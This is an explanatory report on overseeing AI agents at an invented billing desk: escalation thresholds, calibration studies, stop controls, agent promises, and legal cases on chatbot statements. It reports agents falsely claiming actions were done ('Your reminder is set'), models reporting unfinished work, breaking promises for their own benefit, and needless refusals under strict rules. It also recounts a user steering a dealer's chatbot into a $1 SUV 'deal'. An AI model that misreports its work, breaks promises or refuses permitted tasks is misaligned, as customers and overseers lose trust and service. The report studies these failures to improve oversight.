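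A constant error is also easy to correct by raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90. The expensive cases are those where the agent is very confident but almost certainly wrong. If it reports a 97% chance of being right when the true chance is 5%, acting alone costs $47.50, while handing the decision to a person costs $7.50. That $40 difference equals the loss from 32 borderline cases.

Shaikh simulated this problem by giving some failing tasks the same warning signals as successful ones. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the disguised failures looked safe. A manager who tracked only escalations would have concluded that the agent was improving.

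### When more cases need review than people can handle

Suppose 300 disputes a day fall below the desk's threshold of 0.85, but the handlers can review only 180. If the other 120 wait, the backlog reaches 600 by the end of a five-day week, which is more than three days' work. If the handlers divide their time equally among all 300, each dispute gets 3.6 minutes instead of six. The desk could also review the 180 most doubtful disputes and let the agent decide the rest.

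To compare these options, suppose the agent's chances of being right are spread evenly between 55% and 85%, with ten disputes at each percentage point. The handlers take the 180 disputes below 73% and get about 9 wrong. The agent decides the other 120 with about 79% accuracy and gets about 25 wrong, for a total of roughly 34 mistakes. If the handlers instead rushed through all 300 at 3.6 minutes each, they would make fewer mistakes only if they were still right at least 89% of the time.

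The shortage has lowered the working threshold from 0.85 to 0.73, as if a review cost $11 instead of $5. The desk manager can use this to argue for more staff. A fourth handler would take the next 60 disputes and save the company about $270 a day after the cost of her time, and a fifth would save about $90 a day.

When mistakes have different costs, the desk should rank disputes by the expected saving from review, (h − p)w, rather than by the agent's confidence alone. Here h is the reviewer's chance of being right, p is the agent's, and w is the cost of a mistake. Reviewing an ordinary dispute at 60% confidence saves $17.50 on average. Reviewing one at 84% saves $55 on average if a mistake would cost $500, so it should go first even though the agent is more confident about it.

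In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) start with a limit on the number of handovers. In their simulated household and maze tasks, a small model passes its least certain steps to a larger one. To set the threshold, they tried every uncertainty score from 100 practice runs and kept the one that brought the number of handovers closest to the limit. Handing over about 15% of steps roughly matched the larger model's success rate.

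Some of that gain came from handing over steps, regardless of which ones. In the household tasks, one small model succeeded 68% of the time alone, 77% when GPT-5.2 took randomly chosen steps, and 81% when GPT-5.2 took a similar number of steps the small model was uncertain about. The steps also went to a model, which doesn't tire, so the 15% doesn't show how many cases people could handle.

### What models do when nobody sets the threshold

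Models have their own tendencies to act or escalate, which may be far from the threshold a company would choose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these tendencies in eight models, two from each of four families: Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral. The models had to predict whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The researchers had records of what people actually did in each case.

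Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable it was, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the hint to see how accurate a prediction had to be before the model would act on it.

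All the models escalated less when the hint implied higher accuracy, but they differed greatly in how often they escalated overall. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to find its "implicit threshold", the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, so these models acted even when they were likely to be wrong almost half the time. It was 85% for Mistral Small and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning the fitted line predicted escalation in most cases even when the hint implied certainty.

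Model size did not explain the differences. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. At the billing desk, a model like GPT-5-mini would not hand over many of the 300 disputes that need a handler, while one like Llama 3.3 would send most of the 1,000 disputes to three people. Changing the model could therefore sharply reduce or increase the handlers' workload, even if the company's policy stayed the same.

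The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The inference is indirect, because factors other than confidence may affect whether a model escalates. The results also show that a model can look well calibrated on average but be poorly calibrated on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's average inferred accuracy was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points underconfident on loans and up to 27 points overconfident on toxic comments.

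The researchers also tried to correct the models' choices. They told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which puts the ideal threshold at 75%, and let them reason longer.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly | GPT-5-mini chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The hint and the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
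| The hint, the costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless the model was also allowed to reason. A deployer who only adds a sentence about costs to an agent's instructions should therefore test whether it changes the agent's choices.

Fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) worked best. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected loss from a mistake and compare it with the loss from escalating. Afterwards it chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which the researchers had left out of training.

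But the hint had given the model its own accuracy, which is the hardest number to get. Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly. When a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the rule, but not to estimate its own chance of being right. A company would have to supply that estimate, perhaps from how often handlers upheld the agent's decisions in similar disputes.

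The study covers yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, and it did not test newer frontier models, whose thresholds may be quite different. It also counts a prediction as right if it matches what people did, so a model that predicts an unfair loan refusal is scored as correct. The exact thresholds will soon be out of date. It seems safer to rely on the finding that they vary unpredictably, so a deployer should measure them again with every new model version.

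### Confidence across several steps

When a billing dispute passes through four agents, the company needs to know how likely the whole chain is to be right. Suppose each agent is right in 95% of disputes and any error spoils the result. The chain is right about 81% of the time if the agents' errors are independent (0.95⁴), 95% if the errors always occur in the same disputes, and 80% if they never coincide. The desk's threshold for escalating to a person is 85%, which lies inside this range, so the agents' individual confidence estimates aren't enough to decide whether to escalate, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

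Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show the same problem with a coin. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, so a confidence of 50% is correct for both. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed only on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

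P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This treats any failed step as fatal, which is too strict for agents that can notice an error and try again.

Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the chance that the whole task will succeed at several checkpoints, and testing the calibration of each checkpoint separately. In their tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. The billing desk should therefore check the confidence reported just before a letter goes out, since it would act on that figure.

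### Asking for a fact or handing over the decision

An agent in doubt can also ask someone for a missing fact and then decide the case itself. Lin and colleagues match the response to the source of the doubt. If an instruction has several valid readings, the agent should ask which one the person meant. If the agent lacks knowledge, it should look it up or defer to someone who has it. If search results contradict each other, it should repeat the query or check another source.

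Asking the customer a question can cost less than escalating the decision. Suppose a customer hasn't said which of two bills she disputes, so the decision agent has only a 70% chance of being right. Acting alone would cost $15 on average, and escalating would cost $7.50. If asking her costs $1 in delay and effort and her answer raises the agent's chance to 95%, the average total is $3.50. This works only if she can answer. She probably doesn't know when a technician replaced her meter, and the company shouldn't make her look for a fact that is in its own records.

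An agent that asks a person for a fact still makes the decision itself. If it asks a handler whether a meter was new in March and she says yes, she has supplied a fact without reviewing the refusal. The trace should not record her answer as an approval.

Low confidence is also an imperfect guide to when help is useful. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, argue that an agent should seek help when help is likely to improve the result. If the readings for a bill are lost, the agent may be very unsure, but a handler without the readings can't do much better. The more serious failure is when the agent acts alone although help would have improved the result, which they call a missed-support error.

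They tested this idea on medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household planning and mathematics, with three models on each. Their software learned from earlier cases when help was likely to be useful. In all 12 combinations of task and model, it asked for help less often than the models did when they chose for themselves, with the share of missed cases held equal. Scores based only on the models' own confidence were less dependable and sometimes led to more requests than the models' own choices. The agents were older ones such as GPT-4o mini, and the help came from stored records, tools and a stronger model, so the results don't show how the method would work with busy staff.

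### Calibrated and still wrong

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still wrongly refuse the dispute over the doubled bill. Suppose the charges match the readings in 500 of the 1,000 daily disputes, and ten of those 500 involve a replaced meter. The agent refuses all 500 and is right about 490, so it correctly reports 98% confidence in each refusal. Nothing in its data distinguishes the ten wrong refusals from the rest. Sending all 500 to handlers would cost $2,500 a day, while the ten mistakes cost $500, so under the escalation rule the agent keeps them all.

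Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove a general limit on learning to defer, in which a program learns from past cases whether a model or a person should decide each new one. Ideally, the program would choose the person whenever she is more likely to be right. But if she relies on information it can't observe, it can use only her average success across cases that look the same to it. When the better choice depends on that information, the program will assign some cases to the wrong decision-maker, and more training on the same data can't remove these errors. The result is mainly mathematical and assumes that both the person and the model are calibrated. The limit is more worrying in practice because real people and models are usually less well calibrated.

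The best remedy is to give the system the missing information. If the account-analysis agent looked up each meter's installation date, it could pick out the ten disputes. Sending only those to a handler would cost about $75 a day, including her occasional mistakes, compared with $500 for the wrong refusals.

A company can also use fixed triggers, which send a case to a person no matter how confident the agent is. The role record's entry about replaced meters is one such trigger. Others might be a second complaint about the same bill, a customer who asks for a person, a household that depends on medical equipment, or a price plan introduced in the past month. Where possible, software should check the company's records for these conditions, because an agent told to watch for them may miss them.

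Fixed triggers use up review time. In the earlier example, if 60 disputes a day meet a trigger, the handlers have time to review only 120 low-confidence cases, and the working threshold falls from 73% to 67%. Triggers also cover only problems that somebody has already noticed.

### Stopping before the step that is hard to undo

An escalation is useful only if the agents wait for the answer. At the billing desk, they can read accounts and recalculate charges without affecting anyone, but once they send a letter, the customer may pay the bill and stop disputing it. The main checkpoint therefore belongs after the decision agent makes its proposal and before the messaging agent writes to the customer.

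The harness can enforce this by blocking the next step. The messaging system could block any refusal unless the record shows either a handler's decision or a confidence above the threshold with no fixed trigger. A payment system could hold credits in the same way.

Waiting until late in a task usually gives the agent more evidence about its chance of success. In Shaikh's simulation, a simple rule that ignored the value of this evidence handed over 62% of tasks at the first step and 68% in total, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. A rule that accounted for the value of waiting handed over 40% of tasks, and 96.0% of the answers were right. In the test with programming models, the estimate of success was no better than chance at the start but clearly informative by the end.

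These results come from models that were only writing text, so waiting did no harm. Some errors justify an earlier check. If the intake agent opens the wrong account, all the later work is useless and a reply may reveal a stranger's data, so the name and address should be checked against the account before the analysis.

The software's warnings also depend on which part of the agent's work it examines. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that uncertainty about a proposed action predicted mistakes better than uncertainty in the reasoning before it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one measure of uncertainty scored 0.71 for actions and 0.60 for reasoning. Another language model judged which steps were mistakes, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the difference.

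### Sending the case to someone who can decide it

An alert is useless if the people who receive it don't know they should act on it. Before the US stock market opened on August 1, 2012, an internal system at the trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the firm's order software. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The software then sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. This was ordinary trading software, but staff could also miss an AI agent's reports of uncertainty if it posts them to a shared inbox.

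The person who receives a decision needs the authority to make it and the knowledge to judge the case. Together, these prevent the responsibility vacuum that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires organizations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A billing desk's system probably falls outside that category, but the requirement makes sense there too, because a customer has to wait for two people if the handler can only recommend a credit.

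The escalation formula can help route cases, because h, the reviewer's chance of being right, differs between people. Suppose the agent has a 55% chance of being right about a dispute with conflicting meter records, while the experienced handler is right about such disputes 95% of the time and a new colleague 60%. The experienced handler's review would save $20 in expected mistakes and the new colleague's only $2.50, so only the first would be worth its $5 cost. But if every meter dispute goes to the experienced handler, the work stops when she is on vacation. Some of these disputes should go to a colleague who can discuss them with her, even though this costs more at first.

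The recipient also needs the right evidence. In Shaikh's design, the small model passes on its partial reasoning, the results from its tools and any documents it found. That may suit another model, but a handler with six minutes can't read it all. She needs the agent's proposed decision and a short handoff record, with a link to the full trace.

The message should also give the specific reason the case reached her, which is probably more useful than a precise confidence score. She would know what to check after reading "two sets of readings for one address", but not after reading "Confidence 71%". Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies in which showing people better-calibrated confidence scores did not lead to better decisions.

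### When nobody replies

Each escalation needs a deadline based on how soon delay would harm someone. For a disputed electricity bill, a handler should decide well before payment is due. If she hasn't opened the case halfway to the deadline, the software can send it to a second handler, and later to the desk manager.

The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Many trains have a device that applies the brakes if the driver stops responding, because a stopped train is usually safer than one with no driver in control. The safe outcome for a disputed bill is less obvious. If a missed deadline led to a refusal, the desk would refuse more customers whenever it was short of staff. If it led to a credit instead, the company would pay for its own delays, and some customers might learn to complain on busy days.

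The safer default is to put the disputed amount on hold. The company would not charge a late fee, send reminders or cut off the supply until a person has decided. It can easily end the hold if the bill is correct, but a customer who really owes the money may then face a larger bill. For very small amounts, granting the credit may be better, since it makes little sense to spend $5 reviewing a $4 charge.

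The right default when nobody answers depends on the work. If an agent finds signs of a gas leak and nobody responds to its request for approval, it should send out the emergency crew anyway.

Managers should count how many cases reach the default. An occasional case may mean that someone was ill, but dozens a week mean that the desk lacks the staff to follow its escalation policy.

### Using reviews to reset the threshold

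The company can use reviews to see how often the agent was wrong and adjust the threshold. But if handlers see only escalated cases, they learn nothing about the ones the agent keeps. Kiyani and colleagues solve this with random checks. Their software scores each case by how likely help is to improve the result, then gets help for every case above a cut-off and for a small random share of the rest.

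The software then adjusts the cut-off based on whether help improved the case. If a random check shows that help improved a case the agent would have kept, the software lowers the cut-off by a large step, so the agent asks more often. If help improved a case that was already above the cut-off, the software raises the cut-off by a small step. If help made no difference, the cut-off stays the same. The step sizes are set to balance at the miss rate the company is willing to accept, for example when the agent misses about 10% of the cases where help would matter.

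At the billing desk, the agent keeps roughly 820 disputes a day instead of handing them to a person. Checking 2% of them would take about 16 reviews a day, or 9% of the handlers' capacity. Each checked dispute represents about 50 unchecked ones, so even one wrong refusal found this way deserves attention.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of missed cases stays near the target whatever order the cases arrive in, but their guarantee allows a margin for chance. With a 2% check rate and 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered, that margin is more than 100 percentage points at 95% certainty, which makes the guarantee meaningless. With 100,000 such cases it is about 14 points, but the desk might need years to collect that many. In the experiments, the share of missed cases did settle near the target. A company of this size would have to rely on experimental evidence rather than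 the proof.

The experienced handler should do some of these checks, because a new colleague might miss the error in a doubled bill. When she finds a mistake, her explanation can be more useful than the change to the cut-off. A note such as "The old meter was still on the account" could become a fixed trigger, but only if someone is responsible for reading these notes and updating the rules.

### Giving staff the power to stop an agent

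Thresholds, triggers and random checks work only if someone designed them for the right problem, and staff may notice something that none of them covers. In Toyota's factories, workers who see a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. If the worker and team leader can't fix it before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. Workers can therefore raise a concern without being sure that it justifies stopping production.

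A billing desk could copy this. Suppose the experienced handler sees a third doubled bill from the same district in one morning, before anyone has written a rule about replaced meters. She presses a button that holds all refusals in that district, including those already on their way to the messaging agent. The desk manager then has until the end of the day to release them, send them to handlers or suspend the decision agent. The AI Act similarly requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to override an output and stop the system.

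The handler should be able to stop part of the agent's work as well as all of it. If she can only switch off the whole agent, three people will have to handle 1,000 disputes a day, and she will hesitate to do that over three odd bills. If the district produces 30 refusals a day, reviewing them all costs $150, which is worthwhile under the earlier rule if she thinks the agent is right about fewer than 85% of them.

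A wrong refusal is usually harder to spot than a badly fitted door in a factory because it looks like a correct one, so handlers need to see enough complete cases to notice a pattern. They also need protection from blame when a stop turns out to be unnecessary, because they will soon avoid pressing the button altogether if a manager counts each one against their productivity.

Someone other than the agent's developer should decide when the refusals can resume, and should tell the handler what the investigation found. If the refusals start again the next morning without explanation, she will probably go back to quietly correcting the odd bills by hand.

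## When an agent makes a promise: whether it can be kept and whom it binds

The messaging agent at the invented billing desk might end a letter with "A colleague will call you tomorrow." The customer may stay at home for the call, or put off complaining to the regulator. Whether anyone calls her depends on facts the agent may not have, such as whether the desk keeps a call list and whether a handler has time to make the calls.

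### What a promise consists of

A commitment is a promise by one party to another to do something under stated conditions and within a stated time. Researchers who study software agents have long written such promises as formulas. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use one with six parts:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

A promise means that x owes y the action α within the time δ once the condition φ holds, unless ρ releases x from it.

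| Part | In "A colleague will call you tomorrow" |
|---|---|
| Who owes (x) | An unnamed colleague, or perhaps the company |
| To whom (y) | The customer |
| What (α) | A phone call, presumably about her bill |
| On what condition (φ) | None |
| By when (δ) | The end of tomorrow |
| How released (ρ) | Not stated; probably if she says she no longer needs the call |

The sentence sounds definite, but no particular person is responsible for making the call. A promise such as "Our billing team will call you about your March bill by 5 p.m. on Friday, unless you tell us you no longer need it" would be easier to keep and to check afterwards.

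When an agent promises that a person will call, the company needs to ask whether the call is possible, whether it has been arranged, and whether the agent was allowed to offer it. The call isn't possible if the messaging agent has no way of asking a person to make it. If the desk has a ticket system for calls, the agent may have made the promise without opening a ticket. Or it may have opened a ticket even though the company offers calls only for disputes above $100. It helps to know which problem the desk has, because the fixes differ. More tools won't help if the agent doesn't use the ones it has, and neither tools nor tickets will stop it from offering calls the company never meant to offer.

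### Promises that nothing can carry out

A language model runs only when something starts it, usually a user's message. A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you at 9 a.m." will not be running at 9 a.m. unless its deployer has given it a scheduler. Tang and colleagues call a promise an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or running conditions can carry it out. Such a promise is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it, so software can detect the problem from the reply and a list of the agent's tools.

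Tang and colleagues distinguish three types of failure. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it offers to email a summary but can't send email. In a temporal failure, the agent won't be running when the action is due. In an agentive failure, someone else must act and the agent has no way to pass on the request. The sentence about the colleague's call is an agentive failure if the messaging agent can't open tickets.

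An agent can promise something it is unable to do. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office and once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

If the agent has the right tool, it can keep the promise but must still arrange to do so. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" if the agent uses a suitable tool in the same turn, for example to create the reminder or open the ticket, and "unanchored" if it doesn't. An agent can also write "Your reminder is set" instead of making a promise, when it has set nothing. They call this a "false action claim". The user can't tell an unanchored promise or a false action claim from a promise that the agent has properly arranged to keep.

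### How often models make them

To measure this, Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise. Of these, 93 asked for reminders or follow-ups. The rest asked the model to watch for an event, have a person call, send something later, or remember a fact for the next conversation, with 50 requests of each kind. They sent the requests to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B.

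Each model worked in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had basic ones such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling later actions, saving notes for later conversations, or passing cases to a human team. The researchers also varied whether the instructions stated when the model would run, and whether it played a general assistant or a support agent for an invented utility company.

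The four models failed in 45.9% of responses when they acted as general assistants with no tools and no information about when they would run. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and a false action claim in 8.7%. Qwen3.5 failed least often, at 35.5%, and Ministral 3 most often, at 59.7%. The models could decline, since 41.2% of responses openly stated that the model couldn't do the task or explained how the user could get it done.

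GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of responses in the same set-up. None of its 5,860 responses across the whole study contained a false action claim.

The 45.9% failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. With no tools, the small models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something but only 18.8% of requests to watch for an event. The researchers wrote 153 of the 293 requests themselves, partly because they found almost no such requests in public chatbot logs. Across both roles, the models' average failure rate was 26.2% on requests taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% on those taken from customer support. A company whose customers mostly ask ordinary support questions can therefore expect a rate lower than 45.9%.

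The utility-company role is the closest to the billing desk. In this role, the models without tools failed less often, in 30.6% of responses, but 27.3% of their commitments were promises that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. Once the models could open tickets, none of these promises was impossible to keep. A ticket tool therefore seems more useful for a support desk than a scheduler.

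GPT-6.1 Sol, the frontier model in the test, did most of the scoring, including the scoring of its own replies. It also ran with different settings from the small models, so the gap between their 45.9% failure rate and its 4.4% does not come from a controlled comparison. Two people checked 300 of the small models' responses, a sample that deliberately included many promises. The scoring software had caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of the failures it marked. Even if the software was wrong in every such disagreement, the small models' failure rate was at least 31.5%, which is still high enough to matter to a company that runs them to save money.

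### Three fixes and what they cost

An agent can avoid empty commitments by never promising anything, but then it can't help a customer who needs a reminder. Tang and colleagues therefore counted needless refusals, in which the model declined something it could have done. They tried three fixes on the small models. The first told the model facts, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. The second gave it firm rules, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite it if the check found a failure.

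| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | About 7% |
| State the facts | −20.9 points | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Give firm rules | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

Telling the model the facts, including that it will stop running, takes almost no effort and nearly halved the failures when the model had no way to act later. It made no difference when the model had a scheduler, because knowing that it will stop running doesn't make a model use the tool that would start it again. Firm rules roughly doubled the needless refusals, so some users went without reminders that the model could have set.

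Checking and rewriting replies looks best in the table, although it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points in the set-up with memory. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, since the same software chose which replies to rewrite and then scored the results. Rewriting also withdraws the promise without changing the tool calls, so the customer gets an honest reply but the phone call still isn't arranged.

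The billing desk has a simpler option, because it makes only a few kinds of promise. The company could forbid the messaging agent to write about calls and have the ticket system insert the sentence promising a call, with a date, once a ticket exists. This works for common promises that somebody has anticipated. An unusual one would still need a check like the one Tang and colleagues built.

### Promises the agent could have kept

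Some failures remain even when the right tool is available. With a scheduler, the small models left 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call unanchored. Tang and colleagues excluded replies that mainly asked for missing details, such as what time the user wanted the reminder. The unanchored share was 8.6% for promises to remember something and 2.3% for promises that a person would act. GPT-6.1 Sol with a scheduler left 1.2% unanchored, with a margin of error that includes zero.

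These figures cover only the moment when an agent makes a promise. Tang and colleagues cite several 2026 studies of what happens afterwards. Kwan Soo Shin studied agents that accept an instruction about how to work and then break it in the same turn. Nolan Smyth and colleagues studied agents that report work they have not finished. PM-Bench and TriggerBench test whether an agent acts on an intention when the moment arrives. Jerick Shi and colleagues found that models in strategic settings break public promises when doing so benefits them. The company can't predict these failures from a list of tools. To find them, it has to compare what its agents promised with what was done by the deadline.

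People can break an agent's promises too. Suppose the messaging agent opens 200 tickets for tomorrow, each for a nine-minute call. The calls would take 30 hours, but the three handlers have 18 hours between them even if they do nothing else. All 200 promises are anchored, yet at least 80 customers won't get their call. The study's check wouldn't detect this, or a ticket with the wrong date, because it tests only whether the agent used the right tool.

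### Checking authority before the promise goes out

The company can prevent much of this by setting aside the resources for a promise before anyone makes it. If the desk can spare three hours a day for calls, the ticket system can offer 20 slots a day, then move to the next free day when those are taken. Those three hours would otherwise cover 30 reviews, so somebody has to decide that the calls are worth giving up the reviews.

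An agent also needs to reserve money before promising it, because a spending limit alone doesn't stop two copies of the agent from promising the same money. The decision agent's role record allows $15,000 a day for all copies together. Suppose the copies have spent $14,800 by mid-afternoon and two of them check the balance at the same moment. Both see $200 left, and both approve a $200 credit. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a design that prevents this by reserving the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. One copy gets the $200, and the payment system refuses the other copy's request before that copy has told a customer anything.

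Their design also ties a person's approval to one exact payment. The software turns the payment details, including the amount, recipient and account, into a short code that changes if any of them changes. If a handler approves a $240 credit and an agent then requests $420, the code no longer matches and the payment system rejects the request. The permission to pay works only once and soon expires, so the agent can't book the $240 twice or save the approval for another customer.

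Blackburn and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system, and they illustrate it with a scenario, so the paper is best read as a proposal. They designed the system for payments, where the software can safely release the reserved money if a payment doesn't go through. But once the customer has a letter promising her a credit, the reservation has to last until the credit is on her bill, even if that takes a month. The safe order is therefore to reserve the credit, get any approval it needs, and only then send the letter.

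The customer may have an agent of her own, and the company will want to know what that agent may commit her to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, sets this out in signed records called mandates. If the customer is present, she signs the exact purchase and price. If she wants her agent to buy something later, she signs her conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an end date. Another record shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. If she later denies the purchase, the seller can show what she signed.

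A mandate is good evidence of permission, but it covers only what the customer thought to write down. Suppose a similar mandate let an agent switch her to any electricity plan under $90 a month. It would block a $120 plan, but not an $85 plan with a two-year contract.

### Whose promise it is

A wrong promise will sometimes reach a customer despite these checks, and the law then determines whether the company must keep it. The answer depends on the country and the kind of contract, but the main ideas come from much older rules about people who act for others.

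The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often consult, describes several ways in which an employee's promise can bind an employer. The employee has actual authority if the employer's instructions, as she reasonably understands them, cover the promise. She has apparent authority if something the employer said or did leads the customer to reasonably believe she may make the promise. Even if she has neither, the employer can ratify the promise by accepting it afterwards.

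Suppose a clerk at a refund counter is allowed to approve up to $200 but promises a customer $350. She lacks actual authority to promise that much, but she may well have apparent authority, because the company put her behind a counter marked "Refunds" and didn't tell customers about the limit. A meter reader who promises free electricity for life has neither kind of authority, since nothing the company did would lead a sensible customer to believe him.

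The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. A court that follows this view would treat the letter as the company's own statement, and it may then matter little that the software exceeded its limit. What the customer could reasonably believe would still matter because, under ordinary contract law, a letter's meaning also depends on how a reasonable reader would understand it.

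US legislation on electronic contracts takes a similar approach. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Under the version published by the Massachusetts General Court, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A program and a person can form one too. The Colorado Revised Statutes add that the ordinary law for that kind of contract determines its terms. So the company can't escape a contract merely because no employee read the letter, but the Act doesn't settle whether the letter contains a binding promise.

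The Act's drafters were thinking of programs that follow fixed instructions, and their official comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. They also foresaw programs that could act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law to them.

A newer international text, written with AI in mind, reaches much the same result. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists facts that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited from the action. If the utility company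 rented its messaging agent from a vendor, the letter would almost certainly still count as the utility's, but the model law leaves the utility free to claim against the vendor for any loss.

The guide also explains that attribution is only a first step. Attribution establishes that the company said something, and other law determines the legal consequences.

### A chatbot's mistake in court

In the best-known case on a chatbot's statement, Air Canada tried to avoid even that preliminary step. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even after traveling, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within days, but the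 airline refused.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body in British Columbia that handles small claims. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

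Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means that a business carelessly gave a customer false information and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. The decision is not a ruling that companies must keep their chatbots' promises. The usual remedy for negligent misrepresentation is to put the customer where they would have been without the false information. Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, plus interest and fees. Keeping the promise would have given Moffatt the same amount, but in other cases the remedy and the value of the promise can be far apart.

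The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) also carries little formal weight. Business Law Today points out that it is "not a court decision", and courts don't have to follow it. In a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also weakened its own case. It relied on contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, and it didn't explain why a chatbot should be responsible for its own statements. A company with clear terms and a better lawyer might do better on similar facts, but it would probably need a different argument, since the idea that a chatbot is separate from its owner conflicts with every text discussed above.

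### Mistakes the other side should have noticed

A company has a better defense if the customer knew that the promise was a mistake. In December 2023, a user told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, and then got it to "agree" to sell him an SUV for one dollar. He would have had trouble claiming that he believed the dealer meant to make that offer.

Courts have more trouble when programs deal with each other and no person is watching. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. B2C2's programmer had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of another currency, ether, to use when there were no other orders to copy. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off its supply of market prices, and few orders were left on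 the exchange. The exchange's software then automatically bought ether for two customers who had traded with borrowed money. In 13 trades, it paid B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

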